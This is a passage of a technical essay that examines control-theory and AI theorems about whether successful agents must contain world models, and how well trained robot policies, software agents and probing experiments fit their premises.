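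The networks clearly stored a hidden fact that mattered for their success, but the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. The corridor gives no clue about the controls, so when an agent first reaches the fork, it cannot act as well as one that knows them. An agent that knew them would never return to the fork, so the theorem does not cover later visits either.

A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues gives a condition under which transition probabilities can be recovered from memory. The condition is that the values of certain additional goals can be read from memory. These goals are defined so that their values are averages over the next state, so the condition is close to assuming that the probabilities themselves can be read from memory. Success at the original goals does not guarantee that the condition holds.

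### Breadth in place of robustness

In Francis and Wonham's theorem, small changes in the plant rule out controllers that contain too little, such as the single integrator shared between two rooms. In the newer theorems, different goals have the same effect. A robot that always presses right does well at the door test for k = 2, but not for k = 3. As the number of goals grows, only choices that reflect p closely remain good enough. With a single goal, an agent needs to know only which action has the highest value in each state, which it can store without predicting anything else.

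| Result | What varies | Performance required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear internal model principle | The plant, slightly | Error tends to exactly zero | The controller contains a copy of the exosystem's law for each regulated output |
| Wentworth's theorem | The task, set after the summary | Highest expected utility | The smallest summary is equivalent to the posterior |
| Richens and Everitt's theorem | The world, through known interventions | Low regret | The policy determines an approximate causal model |
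| Richens and colleagues' theorem | The goal | Limited failure rate on every goal tested | The policy determines approximate transition probabilities |
| Nayebi's memory theorem | The bet | Low average regret | Memory separates histories that call for opposite confident bets |
| Yamin and colleagues' first theorem | The environment, without notice | Nearly optimal in each environment | Memory separates environments that call for different actions |

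The newer theorems allow for imperfect performance better than the internal model principle, which no longer applies once a controller leaves any lasting error. In the 2025 theorem, the guaranteed accuracy of the model falls gradually as the failure rate rises. The models these theorems derive are also closer to what people usually want from a world model. Unlike a copy of the exosystem, transition probabilities describe the effects of actions, so they can be used to compare plans.

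Success at many tasks does not make an agent robust to changes in its environment. If someone oils the hinge and p rises to 0.6, the robot may still switch from right to left at k = 3, where it would then choose an option that succeeds about 5% of the time over one that succeeds about 95% of the time. The 2025 theorem assumes that the world stays fixed, so it does not imply that the robot will notice the change. An integral controller, by contrast, corrects for a weakened heater without being told what has changed.

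### Where the recovered model is

Suppose someone builds the door robot to follow a list, pressing right for k = 0, 1 and 2 and left for higher values. The investigator recovers 0.3 from its choices, though the robot never stores p or calculates with it. A second robot might estimate p from experience and work out the probability of each number of openings. The 2025 theorem cannot distinguish between the two robots because it uses only their policies, which are the same.

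The proof uses few enough goals that an agent's first choices could be stored in a list. The experimental world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and testing each with 100 pushes, or the equivalent, takes about 200,000 first choices, which would fit on a phone. Handling every goal would need a more compact method, because even a world with only two states and two actions allows 2²³⁰⁴ goals of depth two, a number with 694 digits. But the theorem has no premise about storage, so such a method can't be derived from it.

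Richens and colleagues argue that a network's activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is correct in the sense that anyone who can compute all the network's choices can also run the recovery procedure. But the procedure combines the answers to many separate questions, each asked from the same starting state. While the agent pursues one goal, its activations need not contain the answers for other goals, so they may never encode the whole model at any one time. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), is safer than the later title, which replaces "need" with "contain" and is easily taken to mean that the model is a part of the agent.

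The theorems about memory do concern something inside the agent, but they require only that it not forget. A complete recording of everything the agent has seen separates all distinguishable histories, so it satisfies both Nayebi's memory theorem and the first theorem of Yamin and colleagues, even though it is not a model of what happens next. To get something like a model, Wentworth adds the premise that the summary is as small as possible. Nayebi similarly proves that two agents with minimal memories and vanishing regret on the same tests must store the same distinctions, up to relabelling. Success alone does not make a memory minimal, since extra storage need not lower performance.

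Even a minimal memory need not have parts that match parts of the world. Nayebi derives a property the paper calls "informational modularity" for agents whose tests fall into separate groups, such as questions about the weather and questions about the window. Memory must keep the distinctions each group tests, but a single scrambled number, like the one in the opening section's example, can encode them all.

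## Whether trained AI systems meet the conditions

The premises of these theorems concern how well a system performs and in what surroundings, so we can check them against real systems. One such system is a software agent, a language model that receives a task in words, such as fixing a bug, and then alternates between issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. Another is a robot policy trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. Because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, the simulator picks new masses, sizes and frictions for each trial, a technique called domain randomisation.

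### Optimality and simplicity

The good regulator theorem assumes a regulator that is optimal in the sense of minimising entropy. Both systems were instead trained to raise average reward, and training stops somewhere below the maximum.

If we replace entropy with expected utility, as Wentworth prefers, an approximate version of the good regulator theorem has a short proof. Suppose each state has one right action, any wrong action loses at least 20% of the achievable utility, and the policy falls short of that utility by only 1% on average. The policy can then choose wrongly at most 5% of the time, so its action is nearly a function of the state. If several actions are equally good, the policy can choose among them at random without losing utility.

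Engineers can make a trained system simple in the theorem's sense, which means that it has no needless randomness. Language models normally draw each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, and reinforcement learning adds random variation to a robot's actions so that it tries new things. An engineer can make the language model always produce the most likely word and the robot always take the average action. Both then compute a fixed function of their input, and they would do so even if they had learned nothing.

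This function can be a function of the world's state only if the input determines that state, and a software agent's input does not. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) treats the state of such an agent's environment as hidden and possibly too large to write faithfully into a single prompt. Harwood's version of the theorem allows for uncertainty. In it, the action of an optimal regulator without needless complexity depends only on the probabilities of the states. Such a regulator would have to take the same action after two bug reports that give the same information in different words. Language models sometimes respond differently to such rewordings, so even this weaker conclusion holds only roughly for them.

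### Zero error, autonomy and a predictable exosystem

Many tasks for software agents involve no error to hold at zero, so the internal model principle doesn't apply to them. An agent fixing a bug, for example, stops once the tests pass. The principle is a better fit for an agent that keeps a website's response time at a target for months by adding and removing servers, but this agent isn't autonomous on target. It keeps reading logs while the response time is right, and each log changes the text that determines its next action. If that text keeps growing, the agent's state never repeats, even when traffic follows an exact daily cycle. No function then maps each state of the traffic to a single state of the agent, as with the heater that counted weekdays.

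A robot policy comes closer, because it regulates continuously. Whether it needs zero error depends on the task, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes. A wheeled robot that climbs a slope slightly below its set speed may be good enough. Training can even make zero error undesirable. The objective in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025), for example, balances error against control effort. If training minimises x² + 0.1u² at rest for the plant ẋ = −x + u + 10 from the linear examples, the best policy leaves x at 0.91, because reducing the error further would increase the effort term by more than it reduced the error term. An integral controller would remove the error entirely and so score worse.

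The robot receives joint angles, speeds and perhaps camera images as well as the error, and it keeps using them when it is on target. It therefore does not meet the error-feedback condition in either the linear or the set-theoretic sense.

Control theorists have defined forms of imperfect regulation. In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, "approximate" regulation keeps the final error within a fixed bound, and "practical" regulation lets the designer make that bound arbitrarily small by tuning. Such schemes are appealing because they give up exact convergence to gain robustness and feasibility, as *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (2019) explains. But showing that a controller with a model achieves a small error does not show that a small error requires a model. The memoryless controller u = −99x from the linear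 examples achieves a small error without one. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) proves that exact robust regulation requires an exact internal model, and constructs its approximate controller separately.

An approximate version is possible if we limit the controller's gain. Suppose a controller for the plant above holds x at 0.1, although its response to an error can be at most four times the size of the error. The plant needs an input of −9.9, and the response to the error can contribute at most −0.4. If the disturbance differs from trial to trial, the remaining −9.5 can't come from a fixed offset, so it must come from memory or another sensor. Real robots have such limits because delays make high gains unstable. But the memory can leak or drift a little, so it need not be an exact copy of anything.

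Some robots face an exosystem with a fixed law, such as a constant payload or a repeating reference path, but gusts and sensor noise follow no such law. In a linear system the principle still constrains the average error, but a neural network is nonlinear, so averaging its equations does not remove the noise. The software agent's exosystem consists of users, other programmers and remote servers, whose behaviour no controller could reproduce without input.

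### Randomised physics as parameter perturbation

Domain randomisation resembles Francis and Wonham's robustness condition, because one controller has to cope with many values of the plant's parameters without being given those values. But Francis and Wonham require zero error after any small change in the plant. Domain randomisation, as *Distilled Domain Randomization* (2021) formulates it, maximises the expected return over a distribution of parameters, so a policy may do badly on rare values if it gains enough on common ones. The simulator also varies only the parameters that an engineer thought to list.

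More importantly, a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, can cope with an actuator of unknown strength without accumulating the error. It can estimate the strength from the first few movements, store the estimate and calculate the right command. Wonham's richness assumption excludes controllers of this kind, but training with domain randomisation rewards them. A network may therefore pass every robustness test by storing facts about the plant instead of the exosystem's law.

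Of the newer results, the first theorem of Yamin and colleagues fits this situation best, because it concerns an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. Under the theorem, the agent's memory must distinguish two environments with different physics only if they require incompatible actions in the same state. If the same actions are nearly optimal in both, the environments count as equivalent, however different their physics.

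Taken strictly, this theorem does not cover a robot either. It requires every nearly optimal policy to reach one exact state with at least some minimum probability, but a robot whose joint angles vary continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state. Rounding the angles would approximately fix this. The theorem also compares the policy with one that knows the physics from the start, so the policy must lose little performance while learning the physics.

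The nearest equivalent for a software agent is training on many code repositories and machines, which differ in programming language, installed tools and much else. The agent can usually look up these facts with a command, so its success does not depend on remembering them.

### Breadth of goals

Software agents pursue a huge range of goals, and an investigator can state new ones in words, so an investigator could try the recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues on such an agent. For example, if a test fails unpredictably, the investigator could ask the agent to commit, before running the test 100 times, to getting either at most k failures or more than k. The proof requires the agent to succeed on only about n goals of this kind for each transition probability, not on every goal of depth n.

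The theorem's other premises are harder to meet. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to a state where the file exists. It also assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, and the rules of a software environment can change. Cifuentes drops the requirement that the agent see everything, but warns that the extended result may fail if slow success counts for less than fast success, as it does for agents with deadlines and budgets.

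A software agent can also often avoid prediction. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues, but argues that task-oriented agents need feedback from their environments and don't have to reconstruct them. An agent that cannot predict whether a change to the code will work can make the change, run the tests and undo the change if they fail. The theorem's goals don't allow this, because the first button press commits the agent. In practice, the actions that commit an agent are mostly ones that nobody can undo, and the theorem's premise about reachable states excludes those.

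Robot policies usually have few goals. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's experimenters supplied the sequence of moves, and the policy carried out one flip of the cube or rotation of a face at a time. If each flip or rotation counts as a goal of depth one, the theorem gives no useful bound.

| Premise | Software agent | Robot policy | Approximate version of the theorem |
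|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | No | No | Yes, for expected utility |
| No needless randomness | Only if engineers switch it off | Only if engineers switch it off | Yes, where one action is clearly best |
| Zero error | Often no error to regulate | Roughly | Only with a further premise, such as limited gain |
| Autonomy on target | No | No | Virgo and colleagues drop the premise, but get a weaker kind of model |
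| Exosystem with a fixed law | No | In part | For the average error in linear systems |
| Robustness to parameter changes | Roughly, across repositories | On average, for the listed parameters | Yamin and colleagues' theorem, if we round the states |
| Breadth of goals | Broad, with many failures | Narrow | Nayebi's for average regret, Cifuentes's for hidden states |

### Integral action in learned controllers

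The principle's clearest implication for learned controllers is that a network that has no memory and cannot measure the load on the plant can't remove the error for every load. Engineers have run into this limit with tokamaks, which confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. In 2022, researchers controlled one with networks that had no memory. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) explains that these networks could not compute an integral of the error, because their commands depended only on the current inputs. A recurrent network could approximate the integral but might overfit the simulator, so the engineers calculated the average past error separately and added it to the network's inputs.

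*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) reports that learned controllers for quadrotors, drones with four rotors, often leave steady errors too. The remedy is again an integral calculated outside the network, but this one leaks, ż = −0.01z + e, so that it doesn't grow too large. As with the earlier leaky integrator, a small steady error remains whenever the load requires a nonzero z.

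Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023) directly tested the effect of parameter changes in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*. In their plant, a pump fills an upper water tank, which drains into a lower one, and the controller must keep the water in the lower tank at a chosen level. The controller was a neural network that received both water levels, the target and the accumulated error. After training on a single simulated pair of tanks, its output did not depend on the accumulated error. It had learned the right pump voltage for each target on those particular tanks.

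The experimenters then varied the tanks' parameters at random during training. By the tanks' equations, holding the same level takes nearly four times as much voltage at one end of the parameter range as at the other, and a controller cannot work out the pump's strength from two steady water levels. Networks trained this way did use the accumulated error. The best version, which started from a simple hand-made controller, tracked five targets on 500 random pairs of simulated tanks. It also worked on real tanks, even after they opened an outlet that let water bypass the lower tank.

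The internal model principle roughly predicts this contrast, as in the earlier example of a plant that develops a leak. But the experimenters supplied the integrator, so the result shows only that varied physics can make a network use an integrator it has been given.

A recurrent network probably cannot build an exact integrator. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) proves that a standard LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, cannot reproduce integral action over all times, because the integral of a persistent error grows without limit, while the LSTM's output is bounded. It can learn the integral over the lengths of time it trains on. The bound matters little for a heater or pump of limited power, but holding a value indefinitely is a greater problem. An LSTM multiplies its stored value at each step by a number below one. If that number is 0.999, the value falls to 37% of its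 original size after 1,000 steps. The network can use its own output to offset this decay, but holding every value in a range exactly would require exactly balanced weights, which training only approximates.

### Estimates of physical parameters

OpenAI's robot hand provides early evidence that a recurrent network can estimate properties of the system it controls. The policy was an LSTM that was not explicitly trained to store physical parameters. The experimenters trained a small second network to predict from the LSTM's internal state whether a parameter was above or below its average. Accuracy was near chance at the start of a trial. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80%, although sizes ranged only from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Accuracy for mass was 50 to 60%, although the heaviest cubes weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. The paper suggests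 that size matters more than mass for turning the cube's faces.

The experimenters also intervened in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The time per flip eventually fell by 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. When they wiped the LSTM's memory after the tenth flip, the hand slowed down and then recovered. When they kept the memory but changed the physics, the hand also slowed down, and it failed more often than after a wipe. That is what one would expect if the network was acting on an estimate that had become wrong. But a wipe erases everything in memory, including the cube's recent movements, so this does not show that the size estimate in particular mattered.

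*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022) describes a simpler case, in which a recurrent network observes an industrial process and sets the gains of a proportional-integral controller. After the network had settled, two directions captured 98% of the variation in its 100 internal numbers, and positions along them tracked the process's gain and time constant. The test varied only these two quantities independently, so the settled state had little else to depend on.

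Both networks stored facts about the plant, but the linear internal model principle does not require a controller to contain such facts, so the results don't confirm it. The results are consistent with the theorem of Yamin and colleagues, but they would count as predicted by it only if someone had shown beforehand which parameter values call for incompatible actions.

Systems with different physics can also require the same actions. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, point out that a heavy quadrotor can move just like a lighter one with weaker motors. Their policy summarises its recent sensor readings and actions in eight numbers. They trained a decoder on 20,000 simulated examples to turn these numbers into a range of possible quadrotors, each described by 19 physical parameters. For recorded flights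 of a real quadrotor, they calculated the motor commands a standard controller would give using the decoded parameters, and compared them with the policy's commands.

On the fastest figure-of-eight flight, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.08 for a decoder that produced a single best estimate. When the experimenters attached a 100-gram weight off-centre during a hover, the eight numbers shifted abruptly and the correlation was 0.81. In simulation, with motors slower than the usual range, a high-level controller that tuned itself on the decoded models had a 23% smaller position error than one with fixed, hand-tuned gains. The models predicted sideways movement under random forces well, but vertical movement less well.

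The eight numbers thus don't distinguish between quadrotors that need similar commands, much as the heater's integral didn't distinguish a worn seal from a colder day. None of the numbers has to represent mass by itself. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a system would learn if it were trained only to succeed at the task, because the training included a penalty for failing to reconstruct the physical parameters.

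Training also shaped the internal states of the robots in *SleepWalking* (2026). These robots walk without cameras, and their networks reconstruct quantities such as the body's velocity. Near the output of a humanoid robot's network, a linear probe explained 76% of the variation in the true velocity but 88% of the variation in the network's reconstruction of it. This fits the idea that the network uses its reconstruction to control the robot, although a probe can't establish that it does.

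In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) offer a rival account of what recurrent states hold. They argue that the hidden state tracks how the best achievable cost would change if the state of the world changed slightly. This gradient depends on the physics, so a probe for mass could succeed by picking up the gradient, even if the network has no separate estimate of mass. Their evidence comes partly from networks they trained to match this gradient, so it doesn't settle what ordinary training produces.

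*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that cycles consistently appear in the hidden states of fully trained recurrent policies as they interact with their environments. These cycles could be the oscillator that the internal model principle requires, or they could be a response to repeating input. A walking robot's sensors, for example, deliver a repeating signal, and even a network with no rhythm of its own would cycle in response. An experimenter could distinguish the two by holding the input constant and checking whether the cycle continues.

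### Networks trained to predict

Language models first learn by predicting text, so experiments on prediction are more relevant to software agents than experiments on robots are. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from a source with three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps track of the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's internal activity reproduced this fractal, although training had rewarded only predicting the next symbol.

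Wentworth's theorem gives a reason to expect a minimal summary to preserve the distinctions between these probabilities, but it does not imply that a linear map will recover them.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a network that predicts accurately has also learned the law behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. This is consistent with the many-task theorems, which imply knowledge of how states change, but not a force law that the network can reuse for a new task. Both experiments used artificial sequences, so they apply to software agents only by analogy.

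Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, examined OpenVLA, a larger model that turns camera images and verbal instructions into robot actions. They found that probes trained on the model's internal activity predicted the difference between representations of successive states better than probes trained on the state representations alone, and concluded that OpenVLA contains a world model. But the probes could have done better even without a world model, because the internal activity also contains information about the action the model is about to choose, and that action helps to predict what will change.

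*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a language model trained to predict what an environment will return after an action, so no theorem is needed to expect it to have a predictive model. Its seven domains include terminals, web browsers and software engineering. In one example, it has to work out that a script will run out of memory and predict the error message. A software agent trained to complete tasks need not be trained to make such predictions. Even if it makes them, it may have no separate module for them, because a single network can provide both a policy and a world model through conditional prediction, as Zhu explains.

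| Network | Demands tested | Relation to the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Water-tank controller | Use of a supplied integrator | Linear principle predicts it in outline |
| Robot hand | Information, response to changed physics, use of memory as a whole | Consistent with Yamin and colleagues' theorem |
| Controller tuner | Information | Consistent with the same theorem |
| Quadrotor policy | Information, response to an added weight | Consistent, but training asked for the information |
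| Walking robot | Information | Consistent, but training shaped the states |
| Recurrent policies with cycles | Evolution in step with the world | Consistent with the principle, but also with a network that only follows its input |
| Transformer on a three-state source | Information, and evolution as beliefs change | Wentworth's theorem predicts the distinctions for a minimal summary, not the linear map |
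| Transformer on orbits | Use of a physical law in a new task | No theorem predicts success or failure |
| OpenVLA | Information about changes of state | Consistent with the many-task theorems |

These experiments hardly test for matching parts, except for the quadrotor decoder, which showed that no unique set of parameters fits. A probe that recovers a quantity from all of a network's activity does not show that any part of the network represents that quantity.

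### Measuring instead of proving

An engineer with access to a network can look for structure directly, which is often easier than checking a theorem's premises. This can also uncover knowledge that the theorem wouldn't establish. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have a good model but plan badly with it. A probe could then find the model even though the agent's choices might not reveal it.

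The usual argument for a theorem over measurement is that a measurement covers only one network. Richens and colleagues note that researchers fit probes to a particular agent and environment, and may have to refit them if either changes. Their theorem applies to any architecture and training method, including systems nobody has built yet. They add that a supervised probe can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both.

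The corridor experiment of Yamin and colleagues illustrates this ambiguity. They trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position from its memory and its action. At the fork, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time for one recurrent network, while always guessing the most common position was wrong 46% of the time. For the network without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing. But the decoder could have learned the corridor's layout on its own and used the agent's memory only to tell whether the controls were swapped.

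Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by editing the internal state. If changing the part that seems to represent a square on a game board changes the network's moves accordingly, the network uses that part. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent responds sensibly to interventions, which already requires a causal model. The objection is weaker when researchers observe the response rather than assume it, because the edit could have had no effect or a senseless one.

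The reply about future systems is also limited, because a theorem applies to a future system only if that system meets the theorem's premises. Someone will have to measure whether the system succeeds at the required goals. Before then, the theorem can establish only that any system with this level of success must make certain distinctions.

That claim can help interpret a failed search. The probe of the robot hand predicted the cube's mass poorly, either because the hand's policy did not need that information or because the probe missed it. If heavy and light cubes required incompatible actions in the same situation, and the policy handled both nearly as well as one that was given the mass, its memory would have to distinguish them, and the probe must have missed the difference.
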